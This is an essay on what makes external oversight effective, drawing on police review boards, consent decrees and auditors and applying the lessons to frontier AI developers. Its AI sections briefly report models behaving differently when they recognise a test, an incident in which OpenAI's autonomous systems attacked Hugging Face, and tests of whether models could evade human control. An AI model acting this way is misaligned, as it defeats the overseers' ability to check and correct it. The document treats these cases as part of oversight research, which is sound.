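# What makes external oversight of powerful institutions effective, and what it implies for AI developers

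## What external oversight is and who carries it out

External oversight is regular scrutiny of an institution by people who do not work for it and should not depend on it. The overseer is the person or body that does this, whatever its legal form. It may be a volunteer board that reads complaints against police officers, an accounting firm that audits a company's books, or a government inspector with a permanent desk inside a bank. Many of these arrangements were set up after a scandal, and researchers have studied several of them closely. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are much newer to outside scrutiny. In 2026, they and several governments were still working out who should check them and with what powers.

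*The Evolution and Growth of Civilian Oversight* (Vitoroulis, McEllhiney and Perez, 2021), a report funded by the US Justice Department, defines civilian oversight of police as "independent, external, and ongoing review" of a law enforcement agency by people outside it. This definition helps distinguish oversight from internal review, lawsuits and regulation. An internal audit department or a police internal affairs unit may work continuously and well, but its staff answer to the managers of the institution they examine. A lawsuit brings in outsiders and can force documents into the open, but it usually begins only after somebody has been harmed, concerns that one claim, and ends when the parties settle or the judge rules. Regulation is harder to separate from oversight. A regulator can write rules for a whole industry, issue licences and fine offenders without looking regularly inside any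 particular company. Where it does look regularly, as bank supervisors do, that part of its work is external oversight.

Independence is the difficult part of the definition. Auditors distinguish first-party audits, in which a company checks its own products; second-party audits, in which a customer or other contractual partner checks them; and third-party audits, in which a supposedly independent outsider does. In *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems across industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that even a third-party auditor may not count as external, because they define external overseers as having no employment or contract with the institution. For example, the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility was a third-party auditor when it assessed the human rights impact of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, but it was not external in this sense because Facebook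 had hired it.

Applied strictly, the no-contract rule would disqualify every accounting firm that audits a listed company, since the company contracts with the firm and pays it. It seems better to treat independence as a matter of degree and examine the arrangement itself. Raji and colleagues take roughly this approach, comparing audit systems on five features: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is from people with a stake in the result, what privileges the auditor has (access, legal immunity), what standards govern the work, and what action must follow the audit.

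### The overseers

Civilian review boards are groups of people outside the police who investigate, review or audit complaints against officers. Washington, D.C., set up the first in 1948, in response to complaints about excessive force against African Americans, and it reviewed only 54 cases in its first 16 years. By late 2019, researchers had counted about 166 oversight agencies in 140 US jurisdictions. Many of these agencies are not boards and may instead consist of a single professional with a staff.

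The field broadly agrees on three models of civilian police oversight, which De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner (2016) examined in *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* with data from the heads of 97 oversight agencies. Investigating agencies employ trained staff who look into complaints separately from the police, as the current Office of Police Complaints in Washington, D.C., has done since 1998. Reviewing boards are the most common kind and usually consist of volunteers. They read the files of completed internal affairs investigations and may recommend more work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a board since 1984. Auditors, which some cities call monitors, examine patterns across many complaints, as well as policies and training. Denver's Office of the Independent Monitor, created in 2004, follows this model. Many newer agencies mix the models, and Vitoroulis and colleagues note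 that there are no comprehensive, systematic data on how any of them perform.

A court can appoint a monitor when a lawsuit ends in a consent decree, a settlement between a government and an institution that the court approves and can enforce. A 1994 federal law lets the Justice Department investigate police departments for a pattern of unconstitutional conduct, and some of those investigations end in a decree. The judge then appoints a person or team to check whether the department is keeping its promises and report the findings. The judge who approved Baltimore's decree in 2017 appointed a team led by the lawyer Kenneth Thompson.

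A corporate monitor does a similar job in a private company. The monitor is an outsider whom the company must accept, usually after misconduct, to check that it is reforming. The bank HSBC had one for five years under its 2012 settlement with US prosecutors over money laundering.

Financial auditors are accounting firms that check whether a company's published accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The company pays them, as the energy trader Enron paid Arthur Andersen until Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Environmental auditors measure a plant's pollution and compare it with the legal limits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the more heavily polluting factories must hire private auditors and send the results to the state regulator.

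Bank examiners are government supervisors who inspect banks, sometimes while based permanently on the premises. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, had about 65 of them on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading operation in London lost the bank about $6 billion.

### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, gives one reason for outsiders to check these companies: people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and decision-makers might not see the danger coming. Another reason is that most of the evidence about a new model is held by the company that built it and hopes to sell it. The company cannot publish all of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*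 (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

For some years outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing comes too late and covers too little. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share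 AI models. The problem began much earlier in development, so in Apollo's view no test of the final version could have caught it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details of the attack came out.

Several kinds of overseer now have some influence over AI developers. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Some of these are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with part of an employee's access. Critics consider the terms of this work narrow. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, the developer's own rules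 for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, and METR helps its AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. The US federal government worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026). On 29 September it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *AISN #83* describes the accord's commitments as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its six signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no date by which the auditors must finish.

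### From evidence to correction

An outside check can correct a problem only if the overseer sees the evidence, recognises the problem in it and reports it, and someone with the power to act then does so.

An invented example gives a feel for the arithmetic. Suppose an overseer has a 0.9 chance of seeing the relevant evidence, a 0.7 chance of recognising the problem once the evidence is in view, a 0.8 chance of reporting what it recognised, and a 0.5 chance that somebody acts on the report. The chance that the problem ends up corrected is

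0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.252,

or about 25%. No single step looks disastrous, and still three problems in four survive. Now let reformers improve one step. If they raise the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.8, the total climbs to about 40%. If instead they win complete access, so that the overseer is certain to see the evidence, it reaches only 28%. The table gives the result of perfecting each step in turn.

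| Step | Chance in the invented example | Chance of correction if this step became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the evidence | 0.9 | 28% |
| Overseer recognises the problem | 0.7 | 36% |
| Overseer reports it | 0.8 | 31.5% |
| Someone acts | 0.5 | 50% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of improving access, which starts at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. The ranking can reverse with other starting figures. If the overseer saw the evidence only 20% of the time, the total would be under 6%. Raising access to 0.5 would bring it to 14%, while raising the chance of action to 0.8 would bring it to 9%. Deciding where to begin with a real overseer therefore requires a judgment about which step is weakest, which the example can't provide.

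The steps are not independent, but multiplying the figures still works if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Changing one figure can change the others. Suppose tougher consequences raise the chance of action to 0.8, but the institution, which now has more to lose, becomes more guarded, and the overseer's chance of seeing the evidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The total is then 27%, and nearly all of the gain is lost. A change in one step can also improve another. An institution may hand over fuller files if it expects a court to enforce the request. Conversely, an overseer may stop writing difficult reports if nobody acts on them. The calculation also leaves out the problems that the prospect of scrutiny prevents and the people whom an overseer wrongly accuses.

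In practice, overseers control different parts of this chain. A reviewing board starts from the police department's file, so it sees what the department's investigators chose to collect, whereas an investigating agency gathers its own evidence. Few civilian agencies control the outcome. In the survey that Vitoroulis and colleagues used, 44.5% of responding agencies had authority to recommend discipline in misconduct cases, but those recommendations are not binding.

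AI developers also seem weak at acting on what overseers find. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, but outsiders can verify only visible action.

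### Early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude

Loose use of the word "audit" has already caused confusion in AI. In March 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published an account of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ARC was testing whether the models could gain resources autonomously and evade human control. Beth Barnes, who led the work, said in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* she hoped that before anyone built a dangerous system "someone checks whether they're safe". In its account, ARC described itself as a "third-party evaluator" in partnership with both companies. The team later became METR, and some people came to think of it as an auditor with official standing at the labs.

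By the end of May 2024, METR had corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. The work had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight". METR's reasons match the steps above quite closely.

The team did not have enough access to gather the evidence for a proper evaluation. ARC had early versions of GPT-4 but not the one that OpenAI released. It also could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on particular tasks and can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones, and that a reliable judgment of the risk would require ARC to test the final model with its own fine-tuning.

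The evaluators were skilled at recognising a dangerous ability if they encountered one, but a non-disclosure agreement covered everything, and they had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what they found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release.

METR said at the time that it wanted formal arrangements and access commitments but did not yet have them. Its access has grown considerably since then. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose. In October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

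## What civilian review boards have achieved

Civilian review boards have a far longer record than outside evaluators of AI developers, and researchers have tried several ways of measuring what the boards achieve. The findings conflict, partly because there is no agreed measure of a board's success.

### Why success is hard to measure

Complaint counts can be a badly misleading measure of a review board's effect, because victims may report a larger share of misconduct when they trust the board. Suppose officers in a city commit 100 acts of misconduct a year and victims report 20% of them, producing 20 complaints. The city then sets up a board that people trust, and officers become more careful. Misconduct falls by 20%, to 80 incidents, but victims now report 40% of them, so complaints rise by 60%, to 32.

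The complaint count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that victims report, and the city knows only the count. A count of 32 is equally consistent with 160 incidents at the old reporting rate. The table shows two more versions of the invented city.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the board | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Trusted board, better conduct | 80 | 40% | 32 |
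| Trusted board, same conduct | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Intimidating complaints desk, worse conduct | 120 | 10% | 12 |

The city in the last row has the worst police and the best statistics.

Few people who think police used excessive force on them seem to complain. *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (Hickman, 2006), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, cites a 2002 national survey in which three-quarters of the people who had experienced police force thought it excessive. Only about 10% complained to the police department, and about 1% to a review board. When so few people complain, a modest change in their willingness to do so can affect the number of complaints more than a real change in how officers behave.

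The sustain rate, the share of complaints that investigators find proven, has a similar weakness. Suppose investigators in the invented city proved 4 of the original 20 complaints, or 20%. The trusted board brings in 12 more, many from people without witnesses, and investigators now prove 5 of 32. The rate drops to 16%, even though investigators proved more complaints than before. Miller (2002), in *Civilian Oversight of Policing*, a literature review for the Vera Institute of Justice, thought it extremely difficult to compare sustain rates with and without oversight because a board may change the kinds of complaints that arrive.

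Deaths are harder to hide, and journalists count them even when nobody complains. But deaths are rare in any one city, so a real improvement can look like chance variation.

The timing of boards' creation can also bias studies of their effects in either direction. *Civilian Oversight*, an assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, cites a survey of 97 oversight agencies in which nearly eight in ten had grown out of a crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. Cities with boards probably had worse police problems to begin with, so a simple comparison with other cities makes boards look useless or harmful. But a scandal often comes in an unusually bad year, and the next year might have been calmer even without a board. In that case, a before-and-after comparison will overstate the board's effect.

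### Complaints and sustain rates

For years the only national evidence on boards and sustain rates, the share of complaints that investigators prove, came from Hickman's report. It used a federal survey (LEMAS) of 798 police agencies with at least 100 officers. Those agencies received 26,556 complaints about force in 2002. Among city police departments, those with a review board received 11.9 force complaints per 100 officers, compared with 6.6 for those without. Departments with boards sustained 6% of the complaints, compared with 11% for the others. On the face of it, boards increase complaints and lower the sustain rate.

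Department size may explain most of this. City departments with 1,000 or more officers received 11.3 complaints per 100 officers and sustained 6% of them. Smaller departments sustained between 9% and 15%, and the smallest received 4.7 complaints per 100 officers. Boards are concentrated in big cities, and departments that had one averaged 158 force complaints each, compared with 18 for the rest. The figures for large departments are so close to those for departments with boards that the comparison could mainly reflect the difference between big and small cities.

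*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (Terrill and Ingram, 2015) covered far fewer cities in much more detail. It sorted 5,563 allegations from eight US police departments into common categories, covering two years in each city between 2004 and 2008. Departments sustained 10.9% of the allegations. In Fort Wayne and Columbus, internal affairs units did all the investigating. In St. Petersburg, Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg, police also did the investigating, but a citizen board reviewed their decisions or heard appeals. After allowing for the type of allegation, the odds of a sustained finding were 78% higher in these three cities than in Fort Wayne and Columbus. At that difference in odds, a department that would otherwise sustain 10% of allegations would sustain about 16.5%.

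Surprisingly, independent investigation made no clear difference to how often allegations were sustained. In Albuquerque, an independent office investigated the serious allegations, and its odds of a sustained finding were not significantly different from those in the cities that relied on internal affairs. In Portland, where an independent office mainly received complaints and decided which to pass on, the odds were 80% lower, though Portland also had a large number of undecided cases. Perhaps internal investigators write more careful files when they know that outsiders will read them, but Terrill and Ingram's data cannot show whether this happened.

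Eight cities are too few to separate the effect of a board from other differences between the cities. St. Petersburg supplied 72 of the 143 sustained allegations in the three cities with citizen review. Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg also had higher odds of an allegation being sustained than Columbus after the researchers controlled for the type of allegation and who investigated it, so the pattern isn't purely due to St. Petersburg, but it still rests on three cities. It also provides very little evidence about violence, the usual reason for creating a board, because investigators sustained only 21 of 1,108 allegations of improper force across all eight cities.

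### Crime, arrests and deaths

Other researchers have studied outcomes beyond complaints. In *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link*, Ali and Nicholson-Crotty (2020) studied whether oversight makes the public and officers less safe, using data from 217 US cities with more than 100,000 residents from 1981 to 2015. Boards with broad authority were associated with lower violent crime and fewer killings of officers, while boards with narrow authority were associated with higher violent crime. Ali and Pirog (2019) linked boards to smaller racial gaps in disorderly conduct arrests and in killings by police, and the size of the reduction depended on how much investigative authority the board had.

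Both results suggest that weaker boards do less good than strong ones, or even some harm. The Council on Criminal Justice objects that neither study controlled for other changes over the period, including other police reforms. This is a serious problem because a city with the political will to create a strong board may well replace its police chief, rewrite its rules on force and buy new training in the same few years. The measured effect of the board would then include the effects of those changes.

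*The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance* (Kim, 2022) uses propensity score matching to try to make the comparison fairer. This method estimates from a department's characteristics how likely it is to have a board, then compares departments that have one with similar departments that don't. The study used the LEMAS survey, FBI crime figures and Fatal Encounters, a crowdsourced database of deaths involving police. It compared arrests, crime, deadly force, killings of officers and the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Only the clearance rate differed significantly, and it was 2.71 percentage points lower in departments with civilian oversight.

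That result is unfavorable to boards, but it may not hold up. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Matching also accounts only for characteristics that researchers have measured. A recent scandal or a public that has stopped helping detectives could prompt a city to create a board and also lower its clearance rate.

*The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (Krishnamurthy, 2023) is probably the most thorough test so far of whether boards change police behaviour. It covers 242 large cities between 1980 and 2020. It matches each city that created a board with up to 20 others that had the same history of boards over the previous five years, giving more weight to those with a similar population, police budget and number of officers. It then compares how much police behaviour changed over the next five years in the board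 city and in the matched cities, which cancels out national trends and any fixed differences between cities.

Police killings did not detectably fall, and in four of the five years the estimate was a slight increase. Low-level arrests, for offences such as loitering and drug possession, fell by about 9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Arrests of Black residents for these offences did fall in the first year, by nearly 120 per 100,000 people, then returned to their earlier level. The share of homicides that police solved did not clearly change either.

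Krishnamurthy argues that police killings, at about 1,000 a year nationally, are common enough for the method to detect an effect. That seems optimistic. The average city in the data had 1.39 killings a year, so a board that prevented a fifth of them would save about one life every three or four years there. An effect of this size would matter a great deal but could easily go undetected. The study does make it hard to believe that the typical board produces a large and lasting change.

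All of these studies compare whole cities. *Strengthening police oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2025) instead compares officers within Chicago, where complaints reach supervising investigators more or less at random. Some supervisors obtain the sworn affidavits needed to open an investigation more often than others. Because assignment is largely random, later differences between officers are probably due to the investigators. Officers whose cases went to supervisors who obtained affidavits more often received fewer complaints in the first three months of the investigation.

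Jordan and Kim's study is the best evidence that investigation itself can change behaviour, though it covers a short period and measures behaviour by complaints. The effect on arrests was less stable, since officers under the more active supervisors made more arrests before a policing scandal and fewer after it. Jordan and Kim conclude that watchdogs can improve conduct in ordinary times but may backfire when scrutiny is already intense. This is a problem for review boards, because cities tend to create them when scrutiny is intense.

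### Trust and policy

Some supporters care less about these numbers than about whether residents believe complaints get a fair hearing. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested this with 2,503 American adults in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (2025). Each read about an invented officer who had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while serving an arrest warrant. In some versions only the police chief ruled on the officer's conduct. In others a review board also investigated, and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

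On average, adding a board did not make people more confident that the investigation had been fair, although it did reassure those who strongly disliked the police. When the board and the chief agreed, trust in the chief's future decisions did not rise significantly. Trust in the chief fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale when the board found misconduct after the chief had cleared the officer, and by 0.41 points when the chief had found misconduct and the board had not. People tended to side with whichever body had reached the verdict they preferred. When only the board found misconduct, 69% of Democrats agreed with it, while 61% of Republicans agreed with the chief.

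The experiment used a short story about a fictional officer, so it can't show how a real board affects a city over ten years. But it does show a problem with using trust in the police to measure a board's success. An independent board is valuable largely because it sometimes disagrees with the police chief, so a board that endorsed every decision would be useless even though it avoided the loss of trust.

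A board's design may also affect whether people use it. In one of Krishnamurthy's experiments, 1,537 Chicago residents each read about one proposed board. The boards differed in whether members were elected or appointed, and in whether they could discipline officers or only give advice. People were more willing to report misconduct and attend meetings when the board had power over discipline and its members were elected. The effect was greatest in heavily policed neighbourhoods. These are stated intentions, and people may not follow through. But if they do, a city that strengthens its board should expect more complaints, as in the invented example, and should not treat the increase as a sign of failure.

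Overseers have also changed police rules, which the statistics above would not capture well. Miller describes how Merrick Bobb, an outside lawyer whom the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department appointed to monitor it, found that trainees were involved in a third of a cluster of shootings at one station. He recommended stricter rules for pursuits and a more even spread of new officers across the department. In São Paulo, Brazil, the police accepted an auditor's recommendation to shoot to disable instead of to kill. Police killings then fell sharply, and Miller thinks the change may have contributed. More recently, according to Bolts' *Exercises in Futility*, a member of the Dallas board credited the board with a policy that sends people with a suspected mental health condition to hospital instead of jail.

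These examples show that influence is possible, but they come mostly from people describing successes, without a comparison city to show what would have happened otherwise. Bobb and the São Paulo auditor were also professional auditors, so their record is weak evidence about volunteer boards.

### Weak powers as an explanation

The Council on Criminal Justice finds no rigorous research on the impact of civilian oversight or on which model works best, and says that cities thinking of creating a board "may wish to reconsider that strategy". It suggests that civil rights units in prosecutors' offices, or independent commissions with subpoena power, may do better, but it cites no outcome studies of those either.

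Practitioners reply that most boards never received the powers they were meant to have. Their professional body, the National Association for Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement, lists what an effective overseer needs, including independence, enough money, unrestricted access to records and staff, and the authority to do its job. Few boards come close to meeting these requirements. In 2003, according to Hickman, only about one in four could investigate independently and had subpoena power, the right to issue legal orders for documents or testimony. In 2016, 64% of boards still lacked subpoena power, according to federal estimates that Krishnamurthy cites. In Krishnamurthy's own data, 89.5% of boards could not discipline officers.

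The reply is plausible, and it fits Ali and Nicholson-Crotty's finding that boards with broad authority tend to get better results. It also fits Krishnamurthy's null result, since an average over mostly weak boards would miss whatever a few strong ones achieved. But it can be used to excuse any failure, because hardly any board has everything on the list. The Council adds that even boards that began with these features mostly fell short later, as they lost money and political support or officials amended the laws behind them. This suggests that a city has to defend a board's powers for years after granting them.

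The studies provide little evidence about which powers matter most, and none isolates the effect of subpoena power. Hickman and Kim each compared departments with and without a board, regardless of the board's powers. Terrill and Ingram sorted cities by who received, investigated and reviewed complaints. Ali and Nicholson-Crotty compared boards with broad and narrow authority, but boards with broad authority tend to have several powers at once. Krishnamurthy recorded only the powers each board had when it was created, and warns against using them to estimate effects because cities change them later.

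There is no good statistical evidence on whether subpoena power reduces misconduct. Police killings may also be the wrong measure of its effect. A subpoena helps a board obtain files and testimony, so a fairer test would compare how often boards with and without the power got the evidence they asked for. The power may also work without being used, if departments hand over records because they know a court could force them to.

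The evidence for other powers is patchy. Results from the three cities in Terrill and Ingram's study support review of finished police investigations, while independent investigation has a null result from one city. Hickman found that departments where citizens could appeal a decision sustained 14% of force complaints, compared with 6% where they could not. But departments with appeals also received far fewer complaints each, so department size may again explain part of the difference. There is little evidence on disciplinary power beyond Krishnamurthy's survey experiments.

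### State laws against boards

State law has prevented some cities from giving their boards more power. News21's *Civilian oversight of police is popular, but does it work?*, an investigation by student journalists, reports that North Carolina law kept Raleigh's board from issuing subpoenas or disciplining officers. Utah's legislature barred civilian bodies from having authority over police department decisions. Krishnamurthy adds that "bill of rights" laws in many states limit how anyone may investigate an officer.

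Arizona used a subtler method. Phoenix approved an Office of Accountability and Transparency in February 2020, after years of police scandals. In 2021 the legislature required any board that investigates misconduct independently to give law enforcement officials a large share of its seats, and Phoenix sued. Joe Clure of the Arizona Police Association defended the rule by comparing police to doctors, lawyers and cosmetologists, whose professional boards consist mostly of practitioners. Outsiders may indeed misjudge decisions that officers make in seconds, but those professional boards mainly decide who is fit to practise. Civilian boards exist because residents doubt that police can judge other police, and a board made up mostly of officers does not provide external oversight.

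Tennessee in 2023 and Florida in 2024 passed laws that stopped local boards from investigating complaints against officers. Newark's board lost powers after a police union took it to court. In December 2025, Bolts' *Civilian Police Oversight* reported that New Jersey cities were still pressing reluctant state officials to allow civilian oversight. In Vermont, the chair of Bennington's new board has been working with a state legislator to gain the power to investigate, issue subpoenas and discipline officers.

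State limits also affect how to read the national studies, because their averages don't distinguish boards weakened by state law from boards that cities designed badly. A state ban applies to every board in the state at once, including those in cities with no recent scandal. Researchers could compare those cities with similar ones in a neighbouring state, which would avoid much of the timing problem described above. The big city-level studies end too early for this comparison. Krishnamurthy's data stop in 2020, and Ali and Nicholson-Crotty's stop in 2015.

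## What consent decrees and court monitors have achieved

Most review boards can only advise the police, whereas a federal judge can enforce a consent decree. Legislatures in Tennessee and Florida have weakened review boards, but they have no such power over a federal court. But most decrees depend on the Justice Department to bring the case, and its interest in police reform changes with the president.

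### From investigation to release

Under the 1994 law, the Justice Department can sue a police department over a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. A single shooting often prompts an investigation but is not enough for a lawsuit. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) counts more than 70 investigations since the law passed and examines the one in Seattle closely.

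In August 2010 a Seattle officer killed John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver who was crossing the street with his carving knife. According to a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and other groups sent to the Justice Department, the officer fired about five seconds after stopping his car. The Justice Department opened an investigation in March 2011. In such cases, its staff and outside experts read policies, training materials and old case files, and they may ride along with officers and interview residents. They look for faults in the police department as a whole and do not prosecute individual officers.

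In December 2011 the Justice Department published its finding that Seattle police had a practice of using excessive force. It also raised concerns about discrimination but did not conclude that it was a practice. Findings have no legal consequences on their own, as Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform* points out, but they give the government a strong position in the confidential negotiations that follow. A city that refuses to negotiate may face a lawsuit, so most settle, which they can do without admitting guilt. Seattle signed in July 2012, 16 months after the investigation opened.

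A settlement becomes a court order only when a federal judge approves it. The judge then appoints a monitor, usually paid by the city, who reports regularly on the department's progress. To be released, a department typically has to stay in "substantial compliance" for two years, which monitors have generally interpreted as meeting 95% of each requirement. Agreements often plan for about five years of oversight, but it lasted twelve years in Los Angeles and thirteen in Seattle.

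Between 1994 and 2008 the Justice Department investigated about 42 jurisdictions and pursued formal reform in 24, according to *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015). Sometimes the department instead sends a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes that the police are free to ignore. The George W. Bush administration preferred these letters, and Goh (2020) used them to compare advice with enforcement.

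### Police killings and lawsuits

Researchers often estimate the effect of federal intervention using difference-in-differences. Suppose police in an investigated city killed 10 people in the year before the investigation and 7 a year afterwards, while police killings in other cities fell from 10 to 9. Killings fell by 3 in the investigated city and by 1 elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the investigation is 2 fewer deaths a year. This assumes that killings in the investigated city would otherwise have fallen by 1, as they did elsewhere.

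As with review boards, a crisis often prompts the intervention, so that assumption is doubtful. If the city normally had 7 killings a year, and the 10 came in an unusually bad year that brought the investigators in, killings would have dropped back to 7 anyway and the investigation saved nobody. The error can also go the other way if policing in the city was getting worse. If killings would have risen to 12 without federal pressure but stay at 10, the investigation has saved 2 lives a year, yet the method will count one extra death against it because the other cities improved. Researchers can check whether killings in the two groups of cities followed similar trends in earlier years, which helps but can't show what would have happened next in the investigated city without the investigation.

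Goh's study of police killings covers more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had some form of federal intervention. It uses Fatal Encounters, the same crowdsourced database that Kim used to study review boards, because official sources miss about half of police killings. Killings fell by 27% in departments where the Justice Department opened an investigation. They fell by 29% after consent decrees with a court-appointed monitor, but did not change significantly after decrees without one. They rose by 85% after technical assistance letters.

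The result for monitors is the most encouraging in this literature. The 29% fall is much larger than any effect Krishnamurthy detected for review boards, and it suggests that a court order achieves little unless somebody checks compliance. But decrees with monitors may also be stricter in other ways, or cover cities whose leaders are keener on reform. The 36 departments are also split among different kinds of intervention, so there are few in each group.

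The 85% increase in killings after letters is a reason to be careful with all of these figures. Goh suggests that police may see a letter as a minor penalty and carry on as before. That would explain why killings didn't fall, but not why they nearly doubled. It seems more likely that the letters went to departments that were already getting worse, or that a few cities produced the result by chance. The same problems could have produced part of the 29% fall.

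Lawsuits are another measure. In *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) studied filings in 23 jurisdictions targeted by the Justice Department, under the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. They found that intervention may be associated with a modest reduction in the risk of a filing. A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance adds that the effect may not last. Studying only targeted jurisdictions avoids comparing troubled departments with ordinary ones, but filings might have fallen anyway if the department was targeted after an unusually bad year. Lawsuits, like complaints, depend on how willing people are to come forward.

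The most detailed study of a single decree is *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, by Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) of Harvard. They combined police records with surveys of residents, interviews with officers and people under arrest, and their own observation. They found that the department had changed a lot over eight years, especially in the last four or five. According to Chanin, they credited the reforms with improvements including less use of force, less racial profiling, and more and better enforcement.

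The study did not compare Los Angeles with another city, so it cannot separate the decree's effects from those of William Bratton's work as chief for most of that period. Bratton and his department also had an interest in the result, though that does not make the findings wrong. He requested the study, and a private foundation that supports the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009). NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported that police officials then hoped to use it to persuade the judge to end the decree.

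### Whether decrees raise crime

Critics say that consent decrees make cities more dangerous. In *Police Reform by Decree* (2023), the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supports police officers, lists higher crime, lower morale and sharply rising costs among the possible consequences. The usual explanation for higher crime is de-policing, in which officers who fear that any encounter could end their career make fewer stops and arrests, and criminals take advantage.

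Early evidence gave some support to the concern that federal intervention causes de-policing. Rushin and Edwards (2017), in *De-Policing*, found that some crime rates rose significantly in cities under federal intervention, compared with unaffected cities. The rise was concentrated in the first years and then faded, which they interpreted as growing pains. Edwards and Rushin (2025), in a second article called *De-Policing*, used updated methods and a much larger dataset. They found no evidence of de-policing, and years after the intervention crime had fallen relative to the comparison group. The newer estimate deserves more weight, partly because the same researchers revised their earlier conclusion.

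The economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) argued that the average combines two very different situations. When an investigation followed a "viral" incident of deadly force, one that caused widespread public outrage, police activity dropped and crime rose sharply. They estimated that these investigations, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, led to almost 900 additional homicides. Other investigations had no effect on the amount of policing, and crime fell.

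If that estimate is right, the harm was large enough to outweigh any plausible reduction in police killings. But public outrage and the investigations came at almost the same time in those five cities, and either could have made officers pull back. Campbell cites Ba and Rivera, who argue that earlier research confused the effects of oversight with those of public outrage. Their results suggest that oversight without outrage can reduce misconduct without changing police activity or crime.

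Campbell's Seattle study comes closest to isolating the effect of scrutiny. It focuses on the months between the announcement of the investigation and the findings, when officers knew federal investigators were watching but nobody had ordered reforms and there was little public outrage. Officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative, with larger reductions in minority neighbourhoods. Campbell found no detectable effect on serious crime, either when comparing neighbourhoods where stops fell by different amounts or when comparing Seattle with other cities. The estimates rule out increases of more than about 2 to 3%.

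Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but more than 90% of the reduction. Officers appear to have cut back where they had the most discretion, and these stops may have been doing little to prevent crime. Their arrest reports also grew by 42 words, or 26%, which suggests they expected someone to read them. Campbell had no data on complaints for the period, so the study doesn't show whether officers treated people better.

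Campbell studied only Seattle, for less than a year. The city is predominantly white and had not seen the anger that followed the deaths in Ferguson and Baltimore. The study therefore doesn't refute Devi and Fryer, whose own distinction would predict much the same result for Seattle. Together, the evidence suggests that federal scrutiny doesn't generally raise serious crime, but that opening an investigation during a public crisis may be risky. Jordan and Kim found something similar in Chicago, where investigators improved officers' conduct in ordinary times but may have worsened it during a scandal.

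These studies also measure something slightly different from what the critics object to. The studies by Devi and Fryer and by Campbell examined investigations, which come before any decree. The Manhattan Institute's sceptical 2023 report *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* does evaluate a decree, but it argues that the decree had little or no measurable impact.

### After the monitor leaves

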